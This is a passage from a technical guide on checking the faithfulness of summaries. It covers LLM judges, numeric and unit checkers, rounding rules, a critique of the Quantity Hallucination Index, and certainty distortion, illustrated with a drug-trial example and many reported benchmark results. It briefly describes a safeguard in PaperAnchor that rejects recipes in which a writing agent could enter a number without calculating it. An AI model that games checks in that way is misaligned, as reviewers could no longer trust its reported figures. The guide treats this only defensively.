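Bai and colleagues show how much a judge's performance can vary between error types. Their January 2026 test measures how well judges can name planted errors. It contains 519 manually checked texts, some of them faithful. The table gives the percentage of texts that each judge labelled correctly without an example in the prompt. InFi-Checker is the researchers' own model, shown here in the version based on Llama 3.1 8B. The item counts are inferred from the published percentages.

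| Type | Items | GPT-5 | o3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | InFi-Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | 85 | 64 | 80 | 79 | 95 |
| Entity | 21 | 57 | 62 | 76 | 90 |
| Circumstance | 29 | 62 | 59 | 59 | 79 |
| Coreference | 64 | 42 | 44 | 9 | 95 |
| Discourse link | 30 | 17 | 0 | 27 | 87 |
| Out-of-source | 38 | 61 | 82 | 87 | 100 |
| No error | 252 | 41 | 80 | 81 | 89 |

GPT-5 labeled only 41% of the faithful texts as faithful. That result may be specific to this task, because GPT-5 scored highest on average of all the models on six other datasets, where the models only had to decide whether the source supported a text. Its average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the two classes) on those datasets was 85.9%, compared with 84.8% for o3 and 81.4% for MiniCheck.

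InFi-Checker's large lead should also be interpreted with caution, because the same procedure planted the errors in its training data and in the test set. On the FRANK summaries, whose errors came from real summarisers, a second version of InFi-Checker based on Qwen3-8B scored 77.2% and GPT-5 scored 76.5%. The table also provides little information about sentence C, because its predicate row combines swapped verbs with forecasts restated as facts and gives no separate figure for lost hedges.

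The training experiments support asking the judge for evidence. InFi-Checker was trained to check a text sentence by sentence, quote the relevant source sentences, and explain and correct each error. Its balanced accuracy was 90.9% with all of these, 75.0% without explanations and corrections, 69.9% without evidence, 61.2% without the sentence-by-sentence format, and 20.6% with none of them. These figures come from training a model to produce each format. Putting a similar format in the prompt did not consistently help the untrained Qwen model.

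### Recall on a known error

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, measured recall by changing one fact in the source passages. In one case, they changed a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games to 35%. A model then answered a question from the altered passages, and the judges compared its answer with the original passages. The errors were therefore known in advance but appeared in naturally written sentences.

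GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote a set of answers and judged all three sets. Recall ranged from 77.8% to 90.6% across the nine combinations of judge and answer set, and Gemini had the highest recall on every set. Pooled recall was only 66.7% when an answer contained both the true and the false value, compared with 84.6% when it repeated only the false one. A judge might likewise miss the error in a summary that gave the weight loss as 4.8 kg in one sentence and 8.4 kg in another. Only 56 of the 275 changes in the main analysis were to numbers and 15 to negation or modality, so these figures do not measure recall for detail errors specifically.

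The judges also flagged many answers that had avoided the planted error. A reviewer examined 25 of these apparent false alarms and found no genuine ones. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, real error. Two were labelling mistakes, and one was unclear.

### Current judges and their confidence

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol against decision models on 2,675 texts from RAGTruth. Three judges had almost the same balanced accuracy but made very different mistakes. The precision values in the table are calculated from the other rates and the number of flawed items (943).

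| Judge | Flawed items missed (%) | Clean items flagged (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9 | 28.8 | 82.7 | 64 | $10.97 |
| jev | 20.6 | 14.4 | 82.5 | 75 | $0.22 |
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5 | 3.2 | 82.7 | 92 | $0.09 |

GPT-6 Sol would suit a medical summary that a person will review, since it misses few flawed texts. Perplexity Decider would suit an automatic filter that must not reject many good texts. Some of GPT-6 Sol's false alarms may be real errors that the annotators missed, as happened in FINAL and *Eval-Pair Matrix*, so an evaluator should read a sample of the flagged items before treating 28.8% as the true false alarm rate. The prompt asked GPT-6 Sol for a verdict and a probability with no explanation, and a prompt that asked for evidence might produce a different balance between missed errors and false alarms.

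The judge's stated confidence is a poor guide to which verdicts need review. Across five kinds of hallucination, GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 88% of its verdicts. A reviewer who checked only the less confident verdicts would miss 69% of its errors.

### One judge or several

Adding judges helps only if they are good at different items. In the tests by Liu, Xue and colleagues, a majority vote among three decision models was less accurate on RAGTruth than the best of the three alone, because the two weaker models could outvote it. A cascade worked better, with the strongest model deciding most items and passing those where its confidence was lowest to the next model. This raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, at a small fraction of GPT-6 Sol's cost. The researchers used the same test data to choose what share of items to pass on, but choosing it on separate data reduced accuracy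 by at most about half a point.

Letting a model judge its own summaries seems less risky than one might expect, at least when the judge has the source. Selvam and Ghosh compared judges on the same answers and found that, on average, a model's recall on its own errors was 0.5 percentage points lower than the other two judges' (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +1.7). Gemini caught 6.0 points more of the errors in its own answers than the other judges did. The estimates for GPT and Grok were nearly 4 points lower, though both were compatible with no difference.

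### Information that the score leaves out

A judge model's internal activity may contain information about a summary's quality that its score does not reflect. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 just before each model rated a news summary. They used a sparse autoencoder to convert this activity into a large set of features, few of which are active at once. They kept the few dozen features that were active mainly on summaries experts had rated well or mainly on ones experts had rated badly. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the expert ratings from those features.

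The researchers trained the probes on 1,280 summaries and tested them on 320. Across two judges and four aspects of quality, the probes agreed with the experts more closely than the judges' own scores did in seven of eight comparisons. For consistency, the aspect closest to faithfulness, using the probe instead of the judge's own score raised agreement from 0.532 to 0.694 for Qwen (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but lowered it from 0.639 to 0.557 for Gemma.

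The probes had an advantage because they learned from expert ratings and the judges did not. When Haldar and colleagues also fitted the judges' scores to those ratings, the scores improved but still did not match the probes. The finding suggests that a low rating for a judge does not always mean the model failed to notice a problem. The finding has limited practical use for now, because a probe needs labelled summaries and access to the model's internals, and its output is still a single number.

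### A useful answer for sentences B and C

For the drug trial, an evaluator could ask for the fields below, which draw on the outputs that Song, Bai, Selvam and their colleagues request.

| Field | Sentence B | Sentence C |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| Faulty words | "8.4 kg" | "reduces hospital admissions" |
| Evidence | S2: "4.8 kg with the drug" | S3: "Among patients under 65", "may also reduce", "not statistically significant" |
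| Fault | Wrong quantity | Hedge, subgroup and caveat dropped |
| Explanation | The summary gives 8.4 kg, but the source gives 4.8 kg | The summary turns a tentative finding about some patients into a definite claim about all of them |
| Correction | Those on the drug lost 4.8 kg on average. | Among patients under 65 the drug may reduce hospital admissions, but the difference was not statistically significant. |

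The prompt should require the judge to copy its evidence word for word from the source and the faulty words from the summary, so that a simple program can check both quotes. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, when judges flagged an answer, they cited a relevant passage 94.0% to 98.5% of the time. However, their statement of the wrong claim contained the false value only 71.0% to 83.6% of the time, because they often paraphrased.

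The prompt should also include separate questions about certainty and scope. The GPT-5 judge in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026), for example, has a separate yes-or-no item for whether a summary preserves diagnostic certainty. For C, the judge should list all three missing qualifiers, because an editor who restored only "may" would still leave a claim about patients of every age.

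## Checking numbers, units and dates

A language-model judge may well catch the 8.4 kg in sentence B, but a program can catch it with less compute and will give the same answer every time. Most of the work is establishing that two quantities describe the same thing. Once that is done and they are in the same unit, comparing them is simple arithmetic.

### A procedure for quantities

1. Extract every quantity from the summary and the source, along with its unit, what it measures, the group it applies to and the time.
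2. Normalise values, units and dates, so that "1.5 million" and "1,500,000" become the same number, and "a year" and "12 months" the same duration.
3. Align each quantity in the summary with the one in the source that measures the same thing in the same group. Ignore the values at this step.
4. Compare the aligned values.
5. If they differ, decide whether rounding or a calculation from the source's figures explains the difference. If neither does, the summary has an error.

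For the weight loss, the first three steps give these records:

| Sentence | Value | Unit | What it measures | Group | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | 4.8 | kg | Fall in average weight | Drug | After 12 months |
| S2 | 1.1 | kg | Fall in average weight | Placebo | After 12 months |
| B | 8.4 | kg | Fall in average weight | Drug | Not stated |

B aligns with the first record. It fails because neither rounding nor any sensible calculation from S2 turns 4.8 into 8.4. The 412 adults in A and the 31% in D match the source exactly.

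Extracting the numbers goes wrong more often than the arithmetic. A program may mistakenly extract the 2 in "type 2 diabetes", which is part of a name, or the 65 in S3, which is an age limit. To avoid such cases, the checker in *PaperAnchor* (2026), which checks figures that an AI agent writes into a scientific paper, ignores bare whole numbers below 10. In a trial summary, the same rule would skip "two deaths".

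A language model that extracts numbers can also misread or invent them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a useful safeguard. Two extractors work separately, and each must quote at least eight consecutive words from the paper that contain the number. A program keeps only the items on which both agree. Another model then reads the quoted passage, without being told which number the extractors reported, and has to say which number it contains. Code checks the arithmetic only after that.

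### The right number for the wrong group

Suppose B had given the drug group's weight loss as 1.1 kg. That figure is in S2, but it belongs to the placebo group, so a checker that looks only for the digits would accept it.

*Nomad* (2026), which covers a system that writes long research reports, uses a rule of this kind. It counts a number as grounded if its normalised value occurs in the cited sources. The rule takes little compute to apply and would flag the 8.4 kg. But a long source contains many numbers, so a wrong figure is more likely to match one of them by accident.

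*NumTrace* (2026), an audit of AI agents that do financial analysis, checks value and binding separately. The value check tests whether the digits and arithmetic are right. The binding check tests whether the number refers to what the claim says it does, by comparing entity, concept, period, unit and scope. The 1.1 kg would pass the value check but fail the binding check on entity. A third verdict covers whether the cited document is authoritative, which matters less when there is only one source.

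Trial results need slightly different fields. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) proposes recording the population, comparator, time and assay (laboratory test) with each value, and marking any that the source does not report. It also allows the answer "incomparable" when two values come from different tests or materials. This is sensible for a summary checker too, because forcing it to match every number produces both false alarms and missed errors.

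### Rounding

A summary may round numbers, so requiring exact equality is too strict. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, accept any value within 5% of the source figure. *NumTrace* instead rounds the source figure to the same precision as the claim and checks whether the digits match, which often gives a different result.

| Source | Summary | Difference | Within 5%? | Correct rounding? |
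|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 32% | 3.2% | Yes | No |
| 4.8 kg | 4.6 kg | 4.2% | Yes | No |
| 4.8 kg | 5 kg | 4.2% | Yes | Yes |
| 1.1 kg | 1 kg | 9.1% | No | Yes |

The fixed tolerance accepts two wrong figures and rejects a correctly rounded one. The rounding rule is better, but it must specify how to treat trailing zeros, since "400 adults" could be an exact count or 412 rounded to the nearest hundred. Words such as "about" help show which is meant.

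A percentage tolerance doesn't work for years, because 5% of 2019 is about 101 years and every date in living memory would match. Katwe and colleagues have a separate mode for dates, but they accept a number if it passes in any mode, so 2016 would pass for 2019 unless their program excludes years from the 5% mode. A summary may give a date less precisely than the source ("in 2019" for "in December 2019") but not more precisely. Checking an expression such as "last Tuesday" requires the publication date.

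Small differences are also hard for learned checkers to detect. The recall of *FinGround* (2026), a system that checks financial answers claim by claim, fell to 71.4% on 50 claims whose invented values were within 5% of the truth. The misses were concentrated in differences of up to 0.3 percentage points and in sums of money off by up to 2%. Numerical tolerance thresholds caught 89% of the near-misses but raised the false alarm rate by 8.3 points. The paper recommends that people verify every number when a small error would matter.

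### Derived figures

A faithful summary can contain a number that the source does not. If the source reports that the drug group lost 4.8 kg and the placebo group lost 1.1 kg, then "The drug group lost 3.7 kg more than the placebo group" is faithful, because 4.8 − 1.1 = 3.7. A checker that accepted any arithmetic would also accept 5.9 kg, the meaningless sum of the two losses.

Requiring the calculation is safer. In *PaperAnchor*, the writing agent supplies a short program, called a recipe, for every number it adds or changes. The checker runs the recipe and does the rounding itself. It rejects recipes that round the result or contain the printed number as a constant, because an agent could otherwise enter an answer without calculating it. For the weight difference, the recipe would be "4.8 minus 1.1", with each input linked to S2. The code in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* covers eleven kinds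 of check, including totals, differences, ratios, percentages of a stated quantity and percentages that should add up to 100.

Correct arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the source supports a number. Suppose the summary said that 128 patients had nausea. That is 31% of 412, correctly rounded, so a check on percentages would pass it. But the 31% in S4 refers to *treated* patients, and the 412 include those on placebo. The source doesn't give the number of treated patients, so nobody can work out how many of them had nausea. *NumTrace* fails such a claim on binding, because the inputs and arithmetic are right but the result measures something else.

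### Five labels for quantity errors

*Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (Zhang, 2026) contains the most detailed test of whether checkers detect wrong quantities. Each of the test's 1,500 items pairs a sentence from a scientific paper with a one-sentence summary, and the checker assigns the pair one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
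|---|---|---|
| Correct | The same quantity, possibly in another unit or notation | 95 °C becomes 368.15 K |
| Unit error | The unit measures a different kind of thing | 12 nM becomes 12 mg/mL |
| Scale error | The value is at least ten times too large or too small | 92% becomes 9.2% |
| Relation error | A reversed comparison, a value attached to the wrong thing, or a change of less than tenfold | "after 24 h" becomes "after 48 h" |
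| Unsupported | An added claim about cause, significance or a record | "the highest ever reported" |

A summary with several faults gets the label for the most serious one, and "unsupported" ranks highest. Sentence B would be labelled a relation error because 8.4 is only 1.75 times 4.8. Giving "1.1 kg" for the drug group would get the same label. The labels therefore do not distinguish a wrong value from a right value in the wrong place, and an evaluator who needs that distinction has to record it separately.

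The main measure is macro-F1 over five labels. Of the six ready-made neural checkers Zhang tested, MiniCheck did best. The table also shows two rule-based programs, a small model that Zhang trained on the task, and general language models given the definitions and four examples.

| Checker | Correct | Unit | Scale | Relation | Unsupported | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.714 | 0.337 | 0.000 | 0.150 | 0.275 | 0.295 |
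| Quantity extractor and unit library | 0.373 | 0.548 | 0.708 | 0.000 | 0.299 | 0.385 |
| Zhang's rule-based verifier | 0.413 | 0.620 | 0.612 | 0.358 | 0.684 | 0.537 |
| Small model trained on the task | 0.855 | 0.923 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.930 | 0.899 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.919 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.881 | 0.844 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.957 | 0.975 | 0.958 | 0.940 | 0.923 | 0.951 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.959 | 0.973 |

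All six ready-made checkers scored exactly zero on scale errors. Zhang concludes that none of them detects a wrong magnitude, but the zero comes from the way the test converts their answers. These checkers say only whether the source supports a text, so Zhang used a fixed rule to turn their verdicts into labels:

1. "Supported" becomes "correct".
2. Otherwise, if the summary contains a trigger phrase that the source lacks, such as "leads to", the label is "unsupported".
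3. Otherwise, if the summary reverses a comparison, the label is "relation error".
4. Everything else becomes "unit error".

The rule never assigns the label "scale error", so a checker that rejected all 240 scale errors would still score zero on them. The same rule would turn a correct rejection of sentence B into a "unit error" and count it as a mistake. Zhang describes this in an appendix but treats it as a limitation of yes-or-no checkers. Even if a checker's yes-or-no verdicts were all correct and the rule happened to label everything except the scale errors correctly, its F1 on unit errors would be 0.66, because the rule would label all the scale errors as unit errors. Its macro-F1 could not exceed (1 + 0.66 + 0 + 1 + 1)/5, or 0.73.

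The "correct" column gives a fairer comparison because the conversion doesn't affect it. MiniCheck's 0.714 is still well below GPT-5.5's 0.957, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 0.295 and 0.951. Two of the other checkers gave degenerate results. VeriFastScore's scores are identical to those of a program that labels everything correct, and Granite Guardian did not recognise a single correct item. This may be due more to the setup than to the models.

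Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote each test summary to contain a requested type of error. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini then labelled the summaries separately and agreed on 1,360. Claude Opus 4.7, which has the top score in the table, decided the other 140, so its score partly measures agreement with its own decisions. A human check of 50 items matched the labels on 47, and all three disagreements were about whether a difference of less than tenfold was a scale or a relation error. The labels look reasonable on that evidence. But errors written to fit a definition are probably easier to classify than accidental ones, and GPT-5.5 and Claude had the definitions in the prompt.

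Zhang's rule-based verifier shows how a procedure like the one above can miss an error. It extracts quantities, converts units, and pairs the quantities by the thing described and the property measured. It then checks for mismatched units, a tenfold difference, a reversed comparison or a value attached to the wrong entity. If it finds none of these, it returns "correct". Going by the published steps, it would pass sentence B, because no step checks for an ordinary wrong number.

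### The same quantity in different units

A checker can also reject a correct number. To test this, Zhang took correct summaries and converted their quantities to equivalent units, producing 181 items. For example, 95 °C became 368.15 K, and 0.5 mol/L became 500 mmol/L. The small trained model accepted only 36.5% of the items. Of its 115 mistakes, 99 were labelled scale errors, which suggests it was comparing digits rather than amounts. DeepSeek V4-Flash accepted 83.4%.

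Adding about 155 converted examples to each training run raised the small model's figure to 98.2% and left its overall score almost unchanged, at 0.902. The same code generated both the training examples and the test items, so the gain applies to those particular conversions. Macro-F1 for a yes-or-no verdict also rose, from 0.791 to 0.828, on 206 claims from SciFact-Open, a separate collection of scientific claims.

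An evaluator can instead convert units in code before comparing, but this works only if the program parses the quantities correctly. Zhang's rule-based verifier has a library of units but accepted only 48.1% of the converted items. An evaluator should therefore test the conversion step on real text from the field. Some conversions also depend on context. For example, a temperature of 5 °C is 278.15 K, but a *rise* of 5 °C is a rise of 5 K. The rounding rule still applies after conversion. The 4.8 kg in S2 is 10.58 pounds, so both "10.6 pounds" and "11 pounds" are faithful.

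### The Quantity Hallucination Index

Katwe and colleagues propose a score for numbers, the Quantity Hallucination Index (QHI), which runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores meant to indicate greater faithfulness. Besides numbers within the 5% tolerance, it accepts exact matches, matching dates, and values that follow from arithmetic on the source. The program links each number to a nearby noun phrase but uses that phrase only to choose between several numerical matches, so it would accept "1.1 kg" for the drug group.

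The formula is a bigger problem than the matching. It uses the quantities in the source (I), in a reference summary (R) and in the generated summary (G). In the table, n(IG) is the number of quantities I and G share, and so on. "Perfect match" means all three texts contain the same quantities. "All fabricated" means the source and reference match, but the generated summary shares no quantity with either.

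| Term | Formula | Perfect match | All fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractiveness | 3n(IRG) / (n(I) + n(R) + n(G)) | 1 | 0 |
| Positive hallucination | 2n(RG) / (n(R) + n(G)) | 1 | 0 |
| Over-focus | 2n(IG) / (n(I) + n(G)) | 1 | 0 |
| Negative hallucination | (n(G) − n(RG) − n(IG) + n(IRG)) / n(G) | 0 | 1 |
| Lost focus | (n(R) − n(IR) + n(IRG)) / (n(R) + n(G)) | 0.5 | 0 |

The first two terms count as good and the other three as bad. QHI raises *e* to the power of each term and divides the sum for the good terms by the sum for all five:

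- Perfect match: (e + e) / (e + e + e + 1 + e^0.5) = 5.44 / 10.80 = 0.503
- All fabricated: (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 1 + e + 1) = 2 / 6.72 = 0.298

A summary with every number right thus scores about 0.50, and one with every number invented scores about 0.30. This is partly because over-focus and lost focus both increase when the summary copies a number correctly. The written definition of over-focus covers only source numbers that the reference leaves out, but the formula counts all source numbers.

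Because each term lies between 0 and 1, the exponentials also restrict the score to between 2/(2 + 3e), or 0.197, and 2e/(2e + 3), or 0.644. Yet one of the paper's case studies reports a QHI of 0.95 for a summary with a correct figure, a value the published formula cannot produce.

Suppose the reference summary of the drug trial gives 412 adults, 4.8 kg and 31%. The source has seven quantities, not counting the 2 in "type 2". The faulty summary, which gives 8.4 kg instead of 4.8 kg, scores 0.45. Correcting that figure raises the score to 0.51. An evaluator could not tell from a score of 0.45 that a figure was wrong.

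A number that appears in both the reference summary and the generated summary but not in the source counts as positive hallucination. This raises the score, even though the number is an error under the definition of faithfulness used here.

The Composite Hallucination Index is the harmonic mean of QHI and similar scores for entities and relations. Katwe and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that one low score would pull the composite down, but the scores have such narrow ranges that this effect is limited. The composite is 0.53 when all entities, relations and numbers match, and 0.42 when the entities and relations match but every number is invented.

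The paper's headline result is a correlation of 0.66 between the composite and human ratings of 16 summarisation systems, higher than for any other score tested. Those ratings average four qualities, including relevance and coherence. For consistency alone, the quality closest to faithfulness, the correlation is 0.25 for the composite, 0.35 for MiniCheck and 0.07 for QHI. Across individual summaries rather than systems, the correlation with consistency is 0.084 for the composite and 0.380 for MiniCheck. QHI's list of unmatched numbers could still be useful to an evaluator, but the score built on it is not a reliable measure of whether the numbers are faithful.

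### How language models handle altered numbers

In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) tested whether language models notice changes to numbers in claims that fact-checkers had investigated. Each model received a claim and the evidence and had to judge the claim true or false. Some changes made a true claim false, and others only restated the number. This fact-checking task resembles checking a summary sentence against its source. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained no examples.

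| Change to a true claim | Correct answer | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | True | 76.2 | 82.7 | 85.4 |
| Number written in words | True | 77.0 | 79.8 | 93.0 |
| Number rounded, with "about" | True | 75.3 | 60.7 | 81.2 |
| Correct range | True | 73.4 | 43.9 | 79.8 |
| Number raised by 10% and written in words | False | 86.4 | 83.6 | 56.8 |
| Number changed by 40% or 50%, rounded, with "about" | False | 93.5 | 95.3 | 68.2 |
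| Random number with as many digits | False | 89.2 | 96.7 | 78.9 |
| Range that excludes the true value | False | 92.0 | 93.1 | 75.0 |
| Minus sign added to a percentage | False | 33.3 | 54.9 | 25.5 |
| Digits replaced by "#" | False | 19.7 | 25.8 | 11.3 |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures are out of date. The two stronger ones caught most large changes, and the error in sentence B, a 75% increase, is a large change. They did worse on the 10% increase. In one case, an unnamed model treated the difference between $300,000 and $330,000 as minor.

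Gemini caught 93.1% of the wrong ranges but was so strict that it rejected more than half of the correct ones, such as "between 20 and 30 percent" for 25 percent. GPT-4o mini was too lenient. A test with only wrong numbers would have made Gemini look excellent, so evaluators also need to include correctly rounded and restated numbers.

Claims with minus signs caused errors because many models treated the signs as typos, though only 51 claims were altered this way. When a summary reports a change, its direction is worth checking separately from its size. Claims with masked numbers caused errors because models filled in the missing value from the evidence. This should matter little for ordinary summaries, which rarely contain "#" signs, but it suggests that a model may be judging what a claim should say instead of what it actually says.

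Putting one example of each kind of altered claim in the prompt made models stricter. Qwen3-32B with reasoning improved from 78.2% to 90.1% accuracy on claims with numbers raised by 10%, but its accuracy on unaltered true claims fell from 86.0% to 71.2%. Wrong answers also tended to come with longer reasoning, about twice as long for Qwen, though harder items could explain both the errors and the length. In simple cases, extracting the numbers first and comparing them in code avoids the trade-off between catching altered numbers and accepting true claims. The model then only has to decide what each number refers to.

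### Invented figures in financial summaries

Besides replacing correct numbers with wrong ones, some summarisers add figures where the source has none. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small language model, on synthetic examples of financial writing. They had the original and fine-tuned versions summarise 240 texts, 80 of them from real company reports. Half of the texts contained no absolute amounts.

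| Version | Summaries flagged for an invented currency amount (%) | Same, where the text had no absolute amounts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Trained on financial writing | 82.5 | 96.7 |
| Also trained on financial questions and calculations | 90.8 | 90.0 |

The abstract gives 98% for the last version, but the tables do not support that figure. One text reported a 142% rise in a company's data centre revenue but gave no sums of money. The version trained on financial writing added revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of $1,038 million, all invented. It seems to have learned what a financial summary usually contains and filled in what was missing.

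Adding calculations to the summariser's training data was associated with more invented figures. Training on calculations did teach some arithmetic, since a version trained only on them got 32% of its answers within 1% of the right value, compared with none for the original. The amount of training does not seem to explain the increase in invented figures, because a version trained on the same number of examples, all of them financial writing, invented figures at a rate of 64.6%. However, that version often got stuck repeating one sentence, which left it less room to invent anything.

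Li and Liu's detector had trouble with invented amounts, which should be the easiest numerical errors to catch because nothing in the source matches them. On real reports that contained amounts, it flagged 35% of the original model's summaries, but manual inspection showed that the figures were correct copies in a different format, which the detector had failed to normalise. In a sample that two people had labelled, it also missed 46.6% of the invented amounts without a currency sign, such as "3.3 billion".

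The retrained models also reused the same figures in summaries of unrelated texts. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the summaries by the version with calculation training. An evaluator can detect this without the source texts by counting how often each exact figure occurs across a batch of summaries and checking any that recur.

### Remembered dates

A model may also replace a date in the source with one it learned in training. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, gave nine models short lists of facts, some deliberately false, to turn into sentences. One list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year, even though the prompt had told it to use only the input and keep all values exactly.

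This seems to be rare. On a five-point scale, faithfulness averaged 4.49 for true inputs and 4.44 for false ones, and the judge that gave the scores was slightly biased toward true inputs. With a different judge, which agreed less well with people, the gap was more than three times as large. The inputs were also simple lists, and a model might behave differently with a long document.

When a summary does replace a date in the source with the correct one, the error is hard for a reader to notice because the new date is true. A language-model judge could miss it for the same reason. Comparing the two years in code catches it, because the source has 2013 and the summary has 1620, so the sentence fails. This check doesn't determine whether the source is wrong, but the mismatch is a good reason for someone to find out.

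## Checking hedges, scope and other qualifiers

A program can find the wrong figure in sentence B by comparing it with S2. Sentence C contains no wrong figure, but it omits all three qualifiers in S3, so a checker has to start from the source and look for qualifiers that the summary should have kept.

### Omission and distortion

A summary can leave out a detail, such as the 14 clinics, if the shorter sentence still follows from the source. Dropping the "may" in S3 makes the summary unfaithful, because "the drug may reduce admissions" can be true when "the drug reduces admissions" is false.

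The same phrase can be a detail in one sentence and a qualifier in another. Suppose a trial report states that two patients over 80 had a stroke. Without "over 80", the sentence still follows from the report, since two patients did have a stroke. But if the report states that *no* patients over 80 had a stroke, dropping "over 80" produces a claim about everyone in the trial, which could be false. A checker that uses a list of protected phrases therefore also has to look at the claim each phrase limits.

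An evaluator can check whether the summary sentence could be false while the source sentence is true. If so, the summary sentence is strictly unsupported. If not, it may still be misleading if an ordinary reader would take it to mean more than the source does. This test identifies only unsupported sentences, so the evaluator has to decide in advance how to treat misleading ones.

Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that a finding without its scope conditions is a different claim, not a weaker version of the same one. They describe the value of a summary as R × U / C, where R is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct, U is whether anyone can act on the summary, and C is the attention it requires. Shortening a text raises its value at first, because C falls. Below some length, the text omits the conditions that make its claims valid, and U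 drops sharply. That length depends on the reader. Someone choosing which papers to read may need only the direction of a finding, but someone writing a clinical guideline needs the conditions too. A summary made for the first reader can reach the second with no indication of its intended use.

This argument is not backed by measurements, and it is about how much harm a missing qualifier does, not whether the source supports the sentence. C is unsupported even if the reader is only screening papers.

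### Kinds of qualifier

The examples below are invented, though some borrow from the drug trial.

| What it limits | Source | Summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The drug may reduce admissions | The drug reduces admissions | Unsupported |
| Quantity | Nearly all patients finished the trial | All patients finished the trial | Unsupported |
| Quantity | Some patients had nausea | Patients had nausea | Misleading: it suggests most patients |
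| Population | Admissions fell among patients under 65 | Admissions fell | Unsupported |
| Condition | The drug is safe when taken with food | The drug is safe | Unsupported |
| Time | The drug was safe for 26 weeks | The drug is safe | Unsupported |
| Time | After 12 months, average weight had fallen by 4.8 kg | Average weight fell by 4.8 kg | Misleading at most |
| Attribution | The manufacturer says the drug is safe | The drug is safe | Unsupported |

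The caveat in S3 that the difference was not statistically significant belongs under certainty, since it limits how strongly the data support the claim.

Some verdicts depend on how one reads a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no word such as "some" or "most". Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, point out that "people benefit from a Mediterranean diet" could refer to some, many or all people. Similarly, S3 supports "The drug may reduce hospital admissions" if the sentence means that the drug may do so for some patients, but not if it means patients in general. The broad reading is the safer rule for a medical summary, because a 70-year-old couldn't tell from the sentence that the finding concerns other people.

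### Measuring certainty distortion

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often language models change the certainty of a text when the task is to keep its meaning. They assume a function c that gives the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1. For a source and its rewrite, the change is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

Certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. If S3 had a certainty of 0.4 and C had 0.95, δ would be 0.55 and the pair would count as an increase.

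Nobody can read c directly off a text. Older models that rate one text at a time gave uniformly high scores and failed to detect controlled changes in certainty. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts:

1. The judge sees them as "Text A" and "Text B", with no sign of which is the original.
2. It reasons about what makes each text sound certain, then chooses one of five answers, from "clearly A" to "clearly B", with "no clear difference" in the middle.
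3. It repeats the comparison with the texts in the opposite order.
4. If the two answers match, that is the result. If they favour the same text but differ in strength, the weaker answer counts. If they favour different texts, the pair is a tie.

Comparing the texts in both orders matters because judges can favour whichever comes first. The final rate gives slight and clear differences equal weight, so a small change of tone counts as much as a lost "may".

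The main test used 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge or similar expression. Five models paraphrased each sentence and also rewrote the findings in the style of *The New York Times* and the radiology sentences in plain language for patients. The table gives the percentage of outputs whose certainty changed.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, plain language | Average |
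|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

News style encourages phrases such as "scientists have discovered", which accounts for some of the distortion. But by the same measure, only 23.9% of human-written news sentences about these findings differed in certainty from the original. That comparison is loose because journalists had other aims and more context. News style also can't explain the changes in plain paraphrases.

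Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Part of this difference could arise because a heavily hedged sentence has more room to become certain than to become tentative. To check this, the researchers compared equal numbers of low-certainty and high-certainty findings. Four of the five models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the low-certainty findings, while the models lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the high-certainty ones.

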